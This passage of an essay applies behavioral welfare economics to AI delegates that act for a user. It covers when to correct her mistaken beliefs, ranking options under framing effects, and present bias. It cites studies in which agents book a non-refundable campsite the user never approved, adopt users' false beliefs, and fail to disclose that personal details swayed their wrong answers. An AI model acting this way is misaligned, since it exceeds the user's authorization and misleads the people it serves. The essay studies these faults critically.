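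These rates leave out the questions that a model gets right, so they are not overall error rates. In September, the most accurate model on the test, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis. To see why the hallucination rate matters, imagine two models that each get 60% of the questions right. With a rate of 59%, a model gives a wrong answer to about 24% of all questions and declines the rest, so 72% of the answers it gives are right. With a rate of 4%, 97% of its answers are right. (The questions are hard and test a model's memory. A delegate that reads the tariff sheet should do much better.)

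The p in the rule is the delegate's chance of being right when Maya disagrees with it, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose the delegate is right 97% of the time, Maya is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and each question has two possible answers. Out of 1,000 questions, only the delegate is right on 97 and only Maya is right on 27. The delegate is therefore right in 78% of their disagreements, which is enough to correct her about the tariff but not about the seat reservation. On a subject Maya knows very well, such as her own allergies, she might be right 99% of the time. The delegate would then be right in only about a quarter of their disagreements and should defer to her.

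A delegate can also be wrong about what Maya wants, in which case the argument for correcting her fails. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an assistant that suggested booking campsites automatically when they became available. The user never accepted. A campsite later became available with a $95 non-refundable deposit, and all three agents tested booked it when their memory contained only the earlier suggestion. In *iPrefBench* (2026), an agent asked to book a round trip without being given dates left the app's pre-filled dates unchanged, apparently without treating them as something to decide.

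### Agents that adopt their users' errors

The rule is useful only if the delegate notices a disagreement, and current agents often accept what the user believes. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed real conversations between programmers and coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents recognized the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Mostly they followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification, though asking will sometimes have been the right response.

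In one illustration, a user sees an error message, concludes that a software package is missing and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing. Models did better on such problems when Ruan and colleagues told them to work out what the user believed and use that in their solution. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reports a related fault, in which agents accepted a user's vague description of a device although they had a tool for checking it.

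Personal information can make the problem worse. Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, warns in *Personalized AI might be taking your side over the truth* (2026) that memory and personalization reduced models' accuracy by as much as 71%. The figure comes from its own researchers. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions about company accounts and added invented details about the user that contradicted the correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83% to 24%, a relative drop of 71%.

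That was the worst result on a test designed to mislead. Accuracy fell when personal information pointed to a wrong answer, but neutral context barely affected it. Most models lost less accuracy when the same personal details came through a simulated memory tool, but they also acknowledged the details' influence less often. On the harder of two sets of tasks, four of the eight models failed to acknowledge that influence in at least 95% of their wrong answers. Maya would have little chance of noticing that her delegate had adopted her mistake.

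In *Recalling Too Well*, a second team at Writer (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested real memory products, which extract short notes from a conversation and supply them to the model later. The team simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked the model a related question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from an answer it had previously got right to the user's wrong one.

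| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The effect on scientific and medical questions was small, which is mildly reassuring for cases like the tariff. Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is that the notes include the user's claim but omit the assistant's objection. When the user had admitted the error during the conversation, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Accurate notes also helped models that had started out wrong, so memory made the models follow the user whether the user was right or wrong.

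Zep, which makes one of the products, objected that the test prompt told models to answer "solely" from the notes, and that Mem0 discards the assistant's messages by default. Zep has a commercial interest in the result, but its point about the prompt is fair. Bensal and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the prompt accounts for part of the effect and the content of the notes for somewhat more. The best remedy they found was to replace the notes with a prose summary of about the same length, which reduced the rate on moral questions to 12.8%, according to Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026).

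Agents that decide what to remember have a similar weakness. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models in two personal-agent systems would rely on a claim the user had made in an earlier chat. They did so in 68.1% of runs when they had saved the claim and 35.6% when they had not. Some of this gap may arise because agents save claims they were already likely to accept. However, a firm instruction not to save claims reduced the rate to that of runs without a saved note, which suggests that saving the claim contributes to the problem.

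Newer models did much better. GPT-5.5 failed in 71% of runs on one system and 53% on the other, while GPT-6 Sol failed in 15% and 13%. But across all models, 38.8% of runs produced a note that gave the claim more authority than the user had given it. If Maya says she thinks the monthly charges are the same, "Maya believes the charges are equal" is a useful note because the delegate can see what to check. If the note is "The charges are equal", the delegate adopts her error and no longer sees a disagreement to weigh.

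### Beliefs that are harder to correct

Some questions have no settled answer that the delegate could look up. Suppose Maya takes a supplement to prevent colds, and researchers disagree about whether it works. She could read every study and reasonably go on buying it. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, Maya has made no choice with a better understanding that the delegate could follow instead of her current one.

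The expected-value rule also favors copying her here, because the delegate can't be very sure that she is wrong. It can still tell her about the disagreement and buy the cheapest version of the same product. But public controversy alone shouldn't stop a correction, since people argue about many things that the evidence has settled. The delegate has to judge the evidence, and should be especially wary of its judgment where its underlying model has a political slant, most obviously in a vote on a contested issue.

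A false belief can also be part of a faith or an identity. Another hypothetical user, Daniel, orders water from a shrine every month because his religion teaches that it heals. His delegate has a laboratory report showing that it is ordinary spring water. If Daniel wanted only to get well, the argument about the tariff would apply here too. But he also orders the water as an act of devotion, and ordering it serves that purpose whatever the water contains.

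It is also hard to say what Daniel would choose without his faith. He might have different friends and plans, and it isn't clear why the choices of that different person should bind him. Correcting Maya's mistake about the monthly charge, by contrast, would leave the rest of her unchanged. Bernheim and Rangel's definition also supports treating the two cases differently, since it requires a conflict with choices the person makes without the misperception, and Daniel may never have made any.

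This protects less than it might seem to. If Daniel has the wrong opening hours for the shrine, the delegate should correct them. If he has diabetes, it should keep ordering his insulin along with the water, because he wants to be well and his religion doesn't forbid medicine. The difficult case is a user who refuses the insulin because of the belief. That dispute is no longer only about a fact, and overriding the refusal would need a stronger justification than the one Mill gave for stopping someone from crossing an unsafe bridge.

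Finally, an error may protect the person who makes it. Suppose Maya wrongly believes that her bank charges $50 for each withdrawal from her savings. She plans to leave the money alone, but only her belief in the fee stops her from spending it on impulse. If the delegate corrected this belief and then did what she would do without it, it would spend the money she planned to save. This is an example of what economists call the theory of the second best, which holds that when several things are wrong at once, fixing one of them can make the overall result worse.

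The delegate can preserve the benefit of Maya's mistake without sharing it. If it knows that leaving her savings alone serves her plan, it can leave them alone for that reason. It can also see when the false belief would hurt her. If her boiler breaks and she would borrow at 25% interest to avoid a fee that doesn't exist, the delegate should pay for the repair from her savings. If she asks whether there is a fee, it should tell her the truth, even though she may then spend some of the money. She can't safely delegate anything to a system that misleads her whenever it expects the result to be good for her.

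## Framing effects, and ranking options when choices depend on presentation

Maya's delegate could settle the tariff question by finding the correct monthly charge, but no such fact will settle her choice of health plan. She keeps Blue when the page labels it as her current plan and picks Green when the label is missing.

Copying her doesn't solve the problem, because what she would have chosen depends on the page she would have seen. If her employer has only one enrollment page, the delegate can predict what she would do there. But many delegates receive options as a table of data or gather them from several websites, so there is no particular page on which to base the prediction. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) asks more generally what people's preference is if they end up in very different situations under opt-in and opt-out systems.

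Framing can have a large effect. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. Other students, the choosers, received no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with cash, but the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12.

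Suppose Maya would behave like the median student in either role, and her delegate has to choose a mug or $5 for her. It would choose the mug if it predicted what she would do as a seller, but the money if it predicted what she would do as a chooser.

Removing the label from Maya's enrollment page doesn't make it a neutral presentation from which the delegate could copy her choice. The page must still list one plan before the other and state the premiums by the month or by the year, and either detail could affect what she chooses. Picking a page at random wouldn't help, because her insurance would then depend on chance.

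### Separating options from frames

Bernheim and Rangel developed a way to rank options that doesn't require a neutral presentation. It separates what a person chooses from the circumstances of the choice. An option is an outcome, such as being on the Blue plan next year. A menu is the set of options available, and a choice situation is a menu together with a frame. "Blue or Green, with the label" and "Blue or Green, without the label" are two choice situations with the same menu. The evaluator needs to know only what the person would choose in each situation, not why.

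Almost any detail could count as part of an option. Someone could describe Maya's options as "Blue, chosen from a labeled page" and "Green, chosen from an unlabeled page". Her inconsistency would disappear, because the two pages would no longer offer the same options, but her choices on one page would no longer be evidence of what she prefers anywhere else.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating features of an option from conditions of choosing by asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A car's color stays the same whoever picks the car, so it is part of the option. A condition of choosing changes when the person delegates the decision. If the label were part of the option, delegating would turn "Blue, chosen by Maya from a labeled page" into "Blue, chosen by the delegate". Maya has never accepted or refused that second option, so the delegate could learn nothing about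 it from her past choices. To learn from her choices, a delegate has to treat such conditions as frames and accept that the choices may conflict. Bernheim and Rangel were writing about a government planner, but the argument applies equally to a personal delegate.

Some circumstances change how good an option is. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) gives the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. A delegate should choose according to the season, because the season isn't a frame. The mug case is less clear. If owning a mug for a few minutes makes people fonder of it, then ownership changes what the mug is worth to them, and $7.12 may be the right price for an owner. Evaluators can disagree about which circumstances count as frames, but the method at least makes that disagreement explicit.

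Delegating a decision can also affect the user's well-being in ways that no choice reveals. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes a person who splits money equally with a partner only to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole sum. He can't show this by choosing to let someone else impose the unequal split, because he would feel guilty about that choice too. If an evaluator assumes that an option is equally good for a person no matter who selects it, the best policy is to choose as the person would. Bernheim notes that this assumption rules out the possibility that people benefit from escaping responsibility, which may be one reason to have a delegate.

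### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel call their ranking the unambiguous choice relation and write it as P*. The definition is short:

x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

"Never" covers every frame and every menu that contains both options. Suppose Maya's employer adds a Red plan that costs $360 a month and has the same $1,000 deductible as Blue. The table shows what she would choose from each menu.

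| Plans on the menu | Blue labeled as her current plan | No label |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | Blue | Green |
| Blue and Red | Blue | Blue |
| Green and Red | Not applicable | Green |
| Blue, Green and Red | Blue | Green |

Maya never chooses Red when Blue or Green is available, so Blue P* Red and Green P* Red. P* therefore rules out Red, but it leaves Blue and Green unranked because she picks Green on the unlabeled page and keeps Blue on the labeled one.

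The delegate can reach this result from her choices alone. In this case, the arithmetic happens to support it too. Red costs $720 a year more than Blue for the same cover, and Red's lower deductible can never save her as much as Green's lower premium would.

If a person chooses consistently within each frame, and any menu can appear in any frame, P* ranks one option above another only when the person prefers it in every frame. Maya prefers the mug to $2, and $10 to the mug, whether she is selling or choosing. At $5, she keeps the mug when selling but takes the money when choosing. P* ranks the mug above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12, and leaves it unranked against the sums in between.

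P* can never form a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, and the person faces a menu with all three options. They can't choose b because a is available, they can't choose c because b is available, and they can't choose a because c is available. But they have to choose something (taking nothing can be an option too), so the cycle is impossible. The same reasoning works for a cycle of any length.

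This proof assumes that the evaluator knows what the person would choose from every finite menu in at least one frame. A delegate that has only seen choices between pairs can still get stuck. Suppose Maya chose a over b, b over c, and c over a. On that record, every option loses to another, and the delegate has no way to choose among the three. If it then learns that she would pick a from the full menu, c no longer beats a, because she has chosen a with c available. Now a is the only option on the menu that nothing beats. (P* is still not a complete ranking. Here a beats b and b beats c, but a does not beat c.)

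Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* is the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice. A criterion overrules choice if it ranks another option on a menu above one the person would pick from that menu. A criterion that ranked nothing would never do this, but it would not help a delegate. P* ranks as much as possible without overruling choice. To see why, suppose another criterion puts x above y and P* does not. Then there must be some situation in which the person chooses y although x is available, so the other criterion overrules choice.

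This does not require the delegate to pick an option the user would have picked from the same menu. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who buys strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing could be best for him, because he chooses it, but so could strawberry, because he prefers it to every other flavor when the decision is easier. Both are acceptable under P*. A delegate could therefore buy him strawberry jam from a shelf of thirty, which he would never have done himself, without contradicting his choices.

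### A rule for the delegate

A delegate can use the relation to remove every option that another available option beats. If one option remains, the delegate chooses it. If several remain, the user's choices do not determine which to pick, so the delegate needs some other reason for its choice.

For Maya, this means the delegate should never enroll her in Red and can't infer from her choices whether to enroll her in Blue or Green. It should sell her mug for $8, keep it if the best offer is $3, and recognize that at $5 it doesn't know what she would want. The delegate doesn't reproduce the effect of whichever page it happens to see or claim to correct her choices by finding her real preference.

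The delegate can ask her about the remaining options, but its question will also have a frame. She may give one answer if it mentions that she is on Blue and the other if it doesn't. It could show her both presentations together and point out that her answer tends to change. If she then picks Green, she at least knows about the effect when she chooses. Bernheim and Rangel would count that answer as one more choice, without automatically giving it priority over the rest.

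If the delegate can't ask Maya, it could keep her current plan unless another one beats it. This protects her from anyone who controls the presentation. Suppose a broker charges $5 for each change of plan. A copying delegate might pay to move her from Blue to Green after seeing one page, then pay again to move her back after seeing another. A delegate that required the new plan to beat the old one would refuse both changes. But Maya would then stay on Blue only because she started there, so her starting plan would affect the outcome much as the label did.

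### Setting suspect choices aside

The delegate can often narrow the options further by pruning, Bernheim and Rangel's term for setting mistaken choices aside, and then applying P* only to the welfare-relevant choices that remain. P* keeps every ranking it had and can rank more pairs, because there are fewer choices to contradict one another.

A delegate has to prune some choices just to cope with slips. If Maya accidentally taps Red even once when Blue is available, Blue no longer beats Red, even if she has deliberately chosen Blue hundreds of times. An insurer could exploit this by designing a page confusing enough to make her pick Red. Unless the delegate set aside her choice on that page, it would lose its only ground for rejecting Red.

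Neither of Maya's ordinary enrollment pages is obviously suspect, since the label tells her something true that she already knew. The delegate could look for better evidence by asking her, after each choice, what the two plans cost. Suppose she can give both premiums after using the unlabeled page but remembers only Blue's after using the labeled one. This would suggest that the label led her to stop reading. The delegate could then discount the choice she made with the label and enroll her in Green. If she knew both premiums each time, the delegate would not have this reason to discount that choice.

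Evidence can also come from knowledge of how people's minds work. In earlier research on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued from neuroscience that repeated drug use disrupts how the brain forecasts rewards, but only when cues associated with the drug are present. They would therefore set aside choices made near those cues and rely on choices made away from them, such as a decision to commit in advance.

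When the evidence is uncertain, they suggest provisionally classing a choice as suspect and checking whether the conclusion changes. A delegate can do this quickly. If the same plan ranks first with and without the doubtful choice, the delegate can go ahead. If the answer changes, it needs to find out whether the choice really is suspect.

Two obvious shortcuts for pruning work badly. The first is to follow what the person usually chooses and ignore the exceptions. What someone usually chooses depends on how frames are counted, and there is no natural way to count them, since a web designer can create a hundred versions of the same page. The rare frame may also be the best one. If only one of Maya's pages explains deductibles in plain language, her choice on that page may deserve more weight than her choices on all the others. The second shortcut is to rely only on choices between two options,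 but P* can then contain a cycle, as it did when the delegate had seen only pairs.

Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* contrasts two ways to decide which choices to trust. The first is to trust only choices that stay the same across contexts, which leaves the options unranked when a person's choice changes with context. The second is to trust choices made after rational deliberation. This may rank the options, but it requires knowing how the person arrived at each choice. A delegate may have some of this information. For example, it might know that Maya spent twenty minutes comparing plans on one occasion and eight seconds on another. However, time spent is a weak sign of deliberation, because someone who understands insurance may need only eight seconds.

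### When inconsistency is widespread

A weakness of P* is that it ranks fewer options as a person's choices become more inconsistent. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that it typically leaves many options unranked, and leaves more unranked as the evaluator collects more data. A new observation can remove a ranking, but it can't create one between two options if the person has already chosen each over the other. A delegate that used P* without pruning would therefore become less decisive as it observed more of its user's choices.

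Bernheim and Rangel accept that P* may rank very little when conflicts are severe, but they prove that it approaches the standard criterion as a person's choices come closer to those of someone who maximizes a single utility function. In the mug example, the values are $3.12 and $7.12, so P* gives no ranking over a range of $4. If the values were $3.12 and $3.22, the range would be 10 cents, and a wrong decision within it could cost Maya no more than 10 cents by either valuation. If the values were equal, P* would give the same ranking as the standard criterion.

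This reply means that a delegate can mostly ignore small framing effects, and that economists can adopt the criterion without first agreeing on how common inconsistency is. But it offers little help with the mug, where one value is more than twice the other, or with the health plans, where the label reverses the choice. In these cases the delegate has to prune or find another method.

Goldin and Reck raise a more practical objection. Researchers usually see each person choose in only one frame, so they can't tell whose choices are consistent. A delegate has the same problem if Maya's employer shows her one enrollment page a year. The delegate could try to predict what she would do on other pages, but the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested often failed to reproduce framing effects in unfamiliar settings. It could also run small tests on her, with her permission.

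### Assuming a cause for the inconsistency

Rubinstein and Salant make stronger assumptions, which let them infer more from the same choices. They assume that a person has a single underlying ranking, and that a known mental process distorts it in different circumstances. The evaluator specifies the process, works out which choices each possible ranking could produce, and keeps the rankings consistent with the person's actual choices.

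One of their examples can be adapted to Maya's lunch. Her delivery app lists dishes alphabetically: curry, pasta, soup. On Mondays she orders soup if it's available and curry if it isn't. On Fridays she orders curry if it's available and soup if it isn't. P* ranks both curry and soup above pasta but can't rank them against each other.

Now suppose she reads down the list and takes the first dish that is good enough, with standards that vary from day to day. If nothing is good enough, she goes back and picks the best. On Mondays she passes over curry and chooses soup, so curry falls short of her standard that day, and soup must be better. On Fridays her standard is lower, and she stops at curry without considering soup, so we can't tell from that choice which of the two she prefers. The only ranking that fits both days is soup, then curry, then pasta. A delegate can read the whole list without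 effort, so it should order soup on Fridays as well.

This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption about how Maya chooses. If she likes curry at the end of the week, the delegate will order her the wrong lunch on Friday. It could test the assumption by listing soup first one Friday. If she takes the first dish that is good enough, she will probably order the soup.

Another of their examples shows that a theory about mistakes can even reverse P*. A person ranks four options on two occasions, from best to worst:

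- c, b, a, d
- d, b, a, c

The person ranked b above a both times. Rubinstein and Salant assume that anyone who reverses two options that are far apart in their true ranking also reverses all the options between them. Of the 24 possible rankings of four options, only (c, a, b, d) and (d, a, b, c) could then have produced both answers, and both put a above b. If the assumption is right, the person made the same mistake both times, and a delegate that followed P* would repeat it.

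The method can also settle Maya's choice of health plan, but the answer depends on how we assume the "current plan" label affects her. Rubinstein and Salant consider a website where highlighting a product can only make it more attractive. If the label works like this, Maya's choice on the unlabeled page reveals her true preference, which is Green. But suppose the label reminds her how well Blue has served her, and without it she pays too much attention to the lower monthly premium. Then she really prefers Blue. Both theories fit her choices perfectly. Goldin and Reck criticize model-based methods in general because the conclusion often depends on which model the researcher picks, and the data may not distinguish between the models.

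### Counting the departures from a ranking

In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester look for the single ranking that comes closest to a person's choices. For each possible ranking, they count how many of the options available in each choice rank above the one the person chose. Each of these counts as a swap, because the chosen option would have to trade places with it for the choice to fit the ranking. They weight the swaps by how often each choice occurs and keep the ranking with the lowest total. That total, the swaps index, measures how inconsistent the person is.

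Suppose a delegate has recorded 100 of Maya's choices of drink:

| Drinks available | Her choice | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and tea | Coffee | 45 |
| Tea and juice | Tea | 45 |
| Coffee, tea and juice | Tea | 5 |
| Coffee and juice | Juice | 5 |

The closest ranking is coffee, tea, juice, which fits 90 of the choices. In each of the other ten, the user passes over one higher-ranked drink, which makes ten swaps, or 0.1 per choice. Any other ranking puts tea above coffee or juice above tea, so it needs at least 45 swaps.

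P* instead ranks juice above coffee, because Maya never chose coffee when juice was available. P* compares two drinks using only the menus that contain both, while the swaps method also uses the indirect evidence that she nearly always prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice. If the ten exceptions were slips, the swaps method recovers what she wants and P* gets it wrong. But she may have a reason, unknown to the delegate, for never choosing coffee over juice.

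Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds a person's true ranking if, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one when both are available. This condition holds for many kinds of random error, including slips and misjudgments of value. It can fail when people overlook a good option, because they may then choose it less often than a worse one.

They tested the index on choices that 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 had made in an earlier experiment. Each person chose a combination of two goods from each of 11 menus. Seventy were consistent, so their swaps index was zero. The index also distinguished mild inconsistency from severe. Two participants would each have been consistent but for two of their 11 choices. One of them had passed over so many better options in those two choices that they required five swaps, while the other's required only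 two.

For a delegate, the method handles occasional accidental taps much better than P* does. It is less suited to framing effects, which are systematic. When the menu contains only Blue and Green, the closest ranking puts the more frequent choice first. If seven of the last ten pages carried the label, Blue ranks first. If the employer drops the label and Maya picks Green for long enough, Green ranks first even if her preferences haven't changed, so whoever designs the page still decides which plan she gets.

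### Learning from people whom the frame does not affect

Goldin and Reck look at other people's choices instead. Their central assumption is that someone who would choose the same option in every frame prefers that option. These people are hard to identify when each person has chosen in only one frame. Goldin and Reck therefore also assume that the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, and that the people who see one frame are similar to those who see the other. Anyone who chooses against the frame would then make the same choice in every frame.

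They applied this to an American company that changed how new employees joined its pension plan. Before April 1998, employees had to opt in, and 49.1% enrolled. After that, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9% were in the plan. The employees who opted in would have enrolled under either system. The 14.1% who opted out would have stayed out under either system. Together they make up 63.2% of employees, and the share of them who prefer to enroll is

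49.1 / (49.1 + 14.1) = 77.7%.

The other 36.8% take whichever option is the default, so their choices don't show what they prefer. Estimates for the whole workforce therefore depend on what one assumes about this group.

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of all employees who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|
| None | 49% to 86% |
| They are no keener to enroll than consistent employees | 49% to 78% |
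| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| They follow it because they have too little at stake to make an effort | 69% |

The first row still holds only if the default pushes everyone the same way. If it pushed some people the opposite way, the data would show only that at least 35% prefer to enroll.

These estimates are more useful to an employer that has to pick one default for everybody than to a delegate with a single user. Maya's choice of health plan changes with the label, so she belongs to the group whose preferences the method can't observe directly. Her delegate could enroll her in the plan preferred by most similar people whose choices don't change with the label. That is a reasonable way to break a tie when her own choices conflict and she can't be reached. But the same kind of inference would put her on a plane when she wanted the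 night train, so the delegate should use it only where her own choices give no answer. Even employees with similar records can have good reasons to prefer different options. Those likely to leave the company within two years were less inclined to enroll, and employees had to stay that long to keep the employer's contributions.

Goldin and Reck also propose looking at circumstances that make people more or less sensitive to a frame without changing what they want, such as time pressure or having to memorize a ten-digit number. The delegate could apply this to Maya's own choices. If her choice changes with the page when she enrolls during a busy lunch break, but she picks Green on both pages when she has a free evening, the delegate has some evidence for Green that does not come from other people. It would have to assume that being in a hurry doesn't affect which plan suits her, which seems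 safe for health insurance.

None of this reveals a bias that is present in every frame. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that an employee might stay out of the pension plan under both systems only because spending money now is tempting. Their method would classify this employee as consistently preferring not to save. P* would give the same result, because it ranks staying out above enrolling for anyone who never enrolls. To detect the mistake, an evaluator would have to vary both the default and when the employee chooses.

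## Present bias and the conflict between now and later

Suppose the employee who stays out of the pension plan refuses to save from this month's pay but would agree today to save from next year's. In that case, her willingness to save depends on how soon she will be paid.

Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choosing as a frame, like the label on Maya's enrollment page, and it creates the same problem for a delegate meant only to copy her. If the delegate orders her Thursday snack on Sunday, it could predict what she would pick on Sunday or what she would pick on Thursday, and these may differ. But people's choices shift in a fairly predictable direction as a reward gets closer, and economists have a simple model of this.

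### The model

In the model, a person choosing now values a series of benefits as

U = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …),

where u₀ is the benefit now, u₁ is the benefit one period later, and so on. Ordinary impatience is δ (delta), which shrinks a benefit by the same proportion for every extra period of waiting. Present bias is β (beta), which shrinks everything that doesn't come immediately, but only once. Someone with a low δ and a β of 1 is impatient but never reverses a plan.

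Suppose Maya's β is 0.7 and her δ is 1, so she has no other reason to discount the future. The shop that owes her a refund has improved its offer to $100 today or $130 in a month, and each dollar is worth one unit of benefit to her when it arrives. Today the $130 is worth 0.7 × 130 = 91 to her, so she takes the $100. If she had chosen a year earlier, β would have reduced the value of both payments, to 70 and 91, and she would have chosen the $130. Her choice reverses in this way for any later payment between $100 and about $143 (100 / 0.7).

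The model also explains how someone can sincerely intend to wait and never do it. Suppose the shop owes Maya twelve refunds, one a month starting today, and makes the same offer each time. Valued today, her possible policies are worth:

- always taking the $100: 100 + 0.7 × 1,100 = 870
- always waiting for the $130: 0.7 × 1,560 = 1,092
- taking the $100 today and waiting every other time: 100 + 0.7 × 1,430 = 1,101

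So even today, she would rather always wait than never wait. But she would slightly prefer to start waiting next month, and next month she will prefer to start the month after.

A delegate with access to Maya's savings can avoid the conflict over a refund. It could accept the later $130, give her $100 from her savings to spend today, and put $100 back when the refund arrives. To Maya today, this is worth 100 + 0.7 × 30 = 121, more than the shop's $100, and she still gets the full $130. This works because money can be moved between dates. Sleep, exercise and snacks can't, and many people have no savings, so the delegate will often have to choose between what its user wants now and what they will want later. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that Maya can't use her savings and has to choose between the two payments.

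### The plan, the moment, or only what both accept

A delegate could follow the plan Maya made in advance, follow her choice on the day, or act only where the two agree.

| Offered instead of $100 today | Her plan | Her choice on the day | Where both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 in a month | Take the $100 | Take the $100 | Take the $100 |
| $130 in a month | Wait | Take the $100 | No answer |
| $150 in a month | Wait | Wait | Wait |

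Economists who use the model often judge welfare by the plan, a standard they call the long-run criterion. It amounts to deleting β from the formula. The best argument for it is that the extra weight Maya gives to the present has nothing to do with any particular month. If money were especially useful to her in June, perhaps because of a holiday, she would already take that into account in January. But she gives June extra weight only when it arrives, and shifts that weight to July a month later, so it is hard to see the extra weight as a judgment about what is worth having in June.

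The argument for trusting choices made in the moment is that people may only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel contrast this with the view that choosing in advance avoids triggering whatever causes lapses of self-control. Suppose Maya plans a trip in January and schedules a museum for every morning. When she gets there, she would rather sit in a café. In January she didn't have to do the walking, and she may have been planning for the person she thinks she ought to be.

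This argument works better for the café than for the refund. On the morning itself, the museum and the café are equally close, so Maya compares them on equal terms, and she knows more than she did in January. With the refund, only the $100 is close. If people appreciate a reward only when it is near, Maya will appreciate the $100 and underrate the $130. A delegate should therefore give more weight to a choice made on the day if both options' costs and benefits are immediate, and less if one option's come later.

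Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone cannot settle which view is right. Asking Maya which of her choices to trust doesn't settle it either, because if she answers in advance, her answer is another choice made from a distance, and the question is whether those choices should have authority.

That is the best reason for acting only where Maya's plan and her choice in the moment agree. Economists often describe a person as a series of selves, one for each date, and accept a change only if it makes no self worse off, a rule called the multi-self Pareto criterion. Under this rule, the delegate doesn't have to decide which Maya is the real one, but the rule doesn't settle what to do about the $130, which is where she needs an answer. Bernheim and Rangel also point out that the usual version, which assumes that each self cares only about the present and the future, has an odd result.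 A plan to consume nothing until the last day of life and everything on that day counts as optimal, even for someone without present bias, because any other plan would leave the last self with less.

Their own ranking, P*, is stricter because it also counts choices that a person reaches step by step. Suppose Maya can have $600 today, $720 in a month or $1,000 in two months. If she could commit today, she would pick the $1,000, which is worth $700 to her now. If she can't commit, she would take the $720 in a month, because the $1,000 would still be worth only $700 to her then. She foresees this, so today she compares $600 with 0.7 × $720 = $504 and takes the $600. Under P*, the $1,000 can't rank above the $600, because she chose the $600 when both were available.

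A longer wait allows more of these steps. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if the periods are as short as days, P* may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement. They therefore consider ignoring the step-by-step choices and keeping only those that settle everything at once. For ordinary decisions about spreading spending over time, the best plan is then the one the person would choose at the beginning. If the first period is short, this standard is nearly the same as the long-run criterion, since only that period gets extra weight.

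This gives some support to following plans, but that support depends partly on a lack of evidence. Nobody can choose what to consume last year, so we can't learn from people's choices how a later self feels about what earlier selves received. Bernheim and Rangel show that the first self's plan prevails if the criterion must hold whatever later selves think about the past.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

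In the refund case, the two rewards arrive at different times. Present bias can also reverse a choice between two things that arrive together, if one of them has delayed effects. In an example from Read and van Leeuwen's *Predicting Hunger* (1998), a healthy option brings a benefit of 25 at first and 200 later, while an unhealthy one brings 100 both times. With Maya's β of 0.7, the healthy option is worth 25 + 0.7 × 200 = 165 at the moment of eating, and the unhealthy one is worth 170. If she chooses a period in advance, β applies to all the benefits, so the healthy option is worth 157.5 and the unhealthy one 140.

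They tested this on 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a free snack to receive a week later, either fruit or something unhealthy such as a chocolate bar or crisps. When the researchers came back, they said everyone could have any snack they wanted and pretended not to know what people had chosen. They also varied hunger by asking either just after lunch or late in the afternoon.

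| When choosing ahead, and on the day | Chose fruit a week ahead | Switched from fruit to an unhealthy snack | Switched from an unhealthy snack to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry both times | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| Full, then hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry, then full | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| Full both times | 74% | 62% | 8% |

About half of the people chose fruit in advance, and roughly one in six took it on the day. Almost all the switches were away from fruit, whereas random changes of mind would have gone in both directions. People who were equally hungry on both occasions switched too, so hunger can't be the whole explanation. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Like the smokers, they knew what the craving felt like and expected to resist it later.

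However, temptation affected the plans too. Among people who would get their snack late in the afternoon, 44% of those who chose just after lunch picked fruit, compared with 22% of those who chose while hungry. So Maya's plan may partly reflect how she felt when she made it. Before a delegate uses a plan to overrule her, it should check whether she made similar plans at other times of day.

The experiment also doesn't establish which snack was better for anyone. The researchers didn't ask people which of their two choices they would stand by.

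### Whether people want to be bound

If people see their choices on the day as mistakes, some should be willing to give up the freedom to make those choices. Economists call anything that restricts or penalizes a person's own future choices a commitment device. Many are informal. In *When Commitment Fails*, John mentions people who shop with a fixed amount of cash and no credit cards, or who don't keep chocolate in the house.

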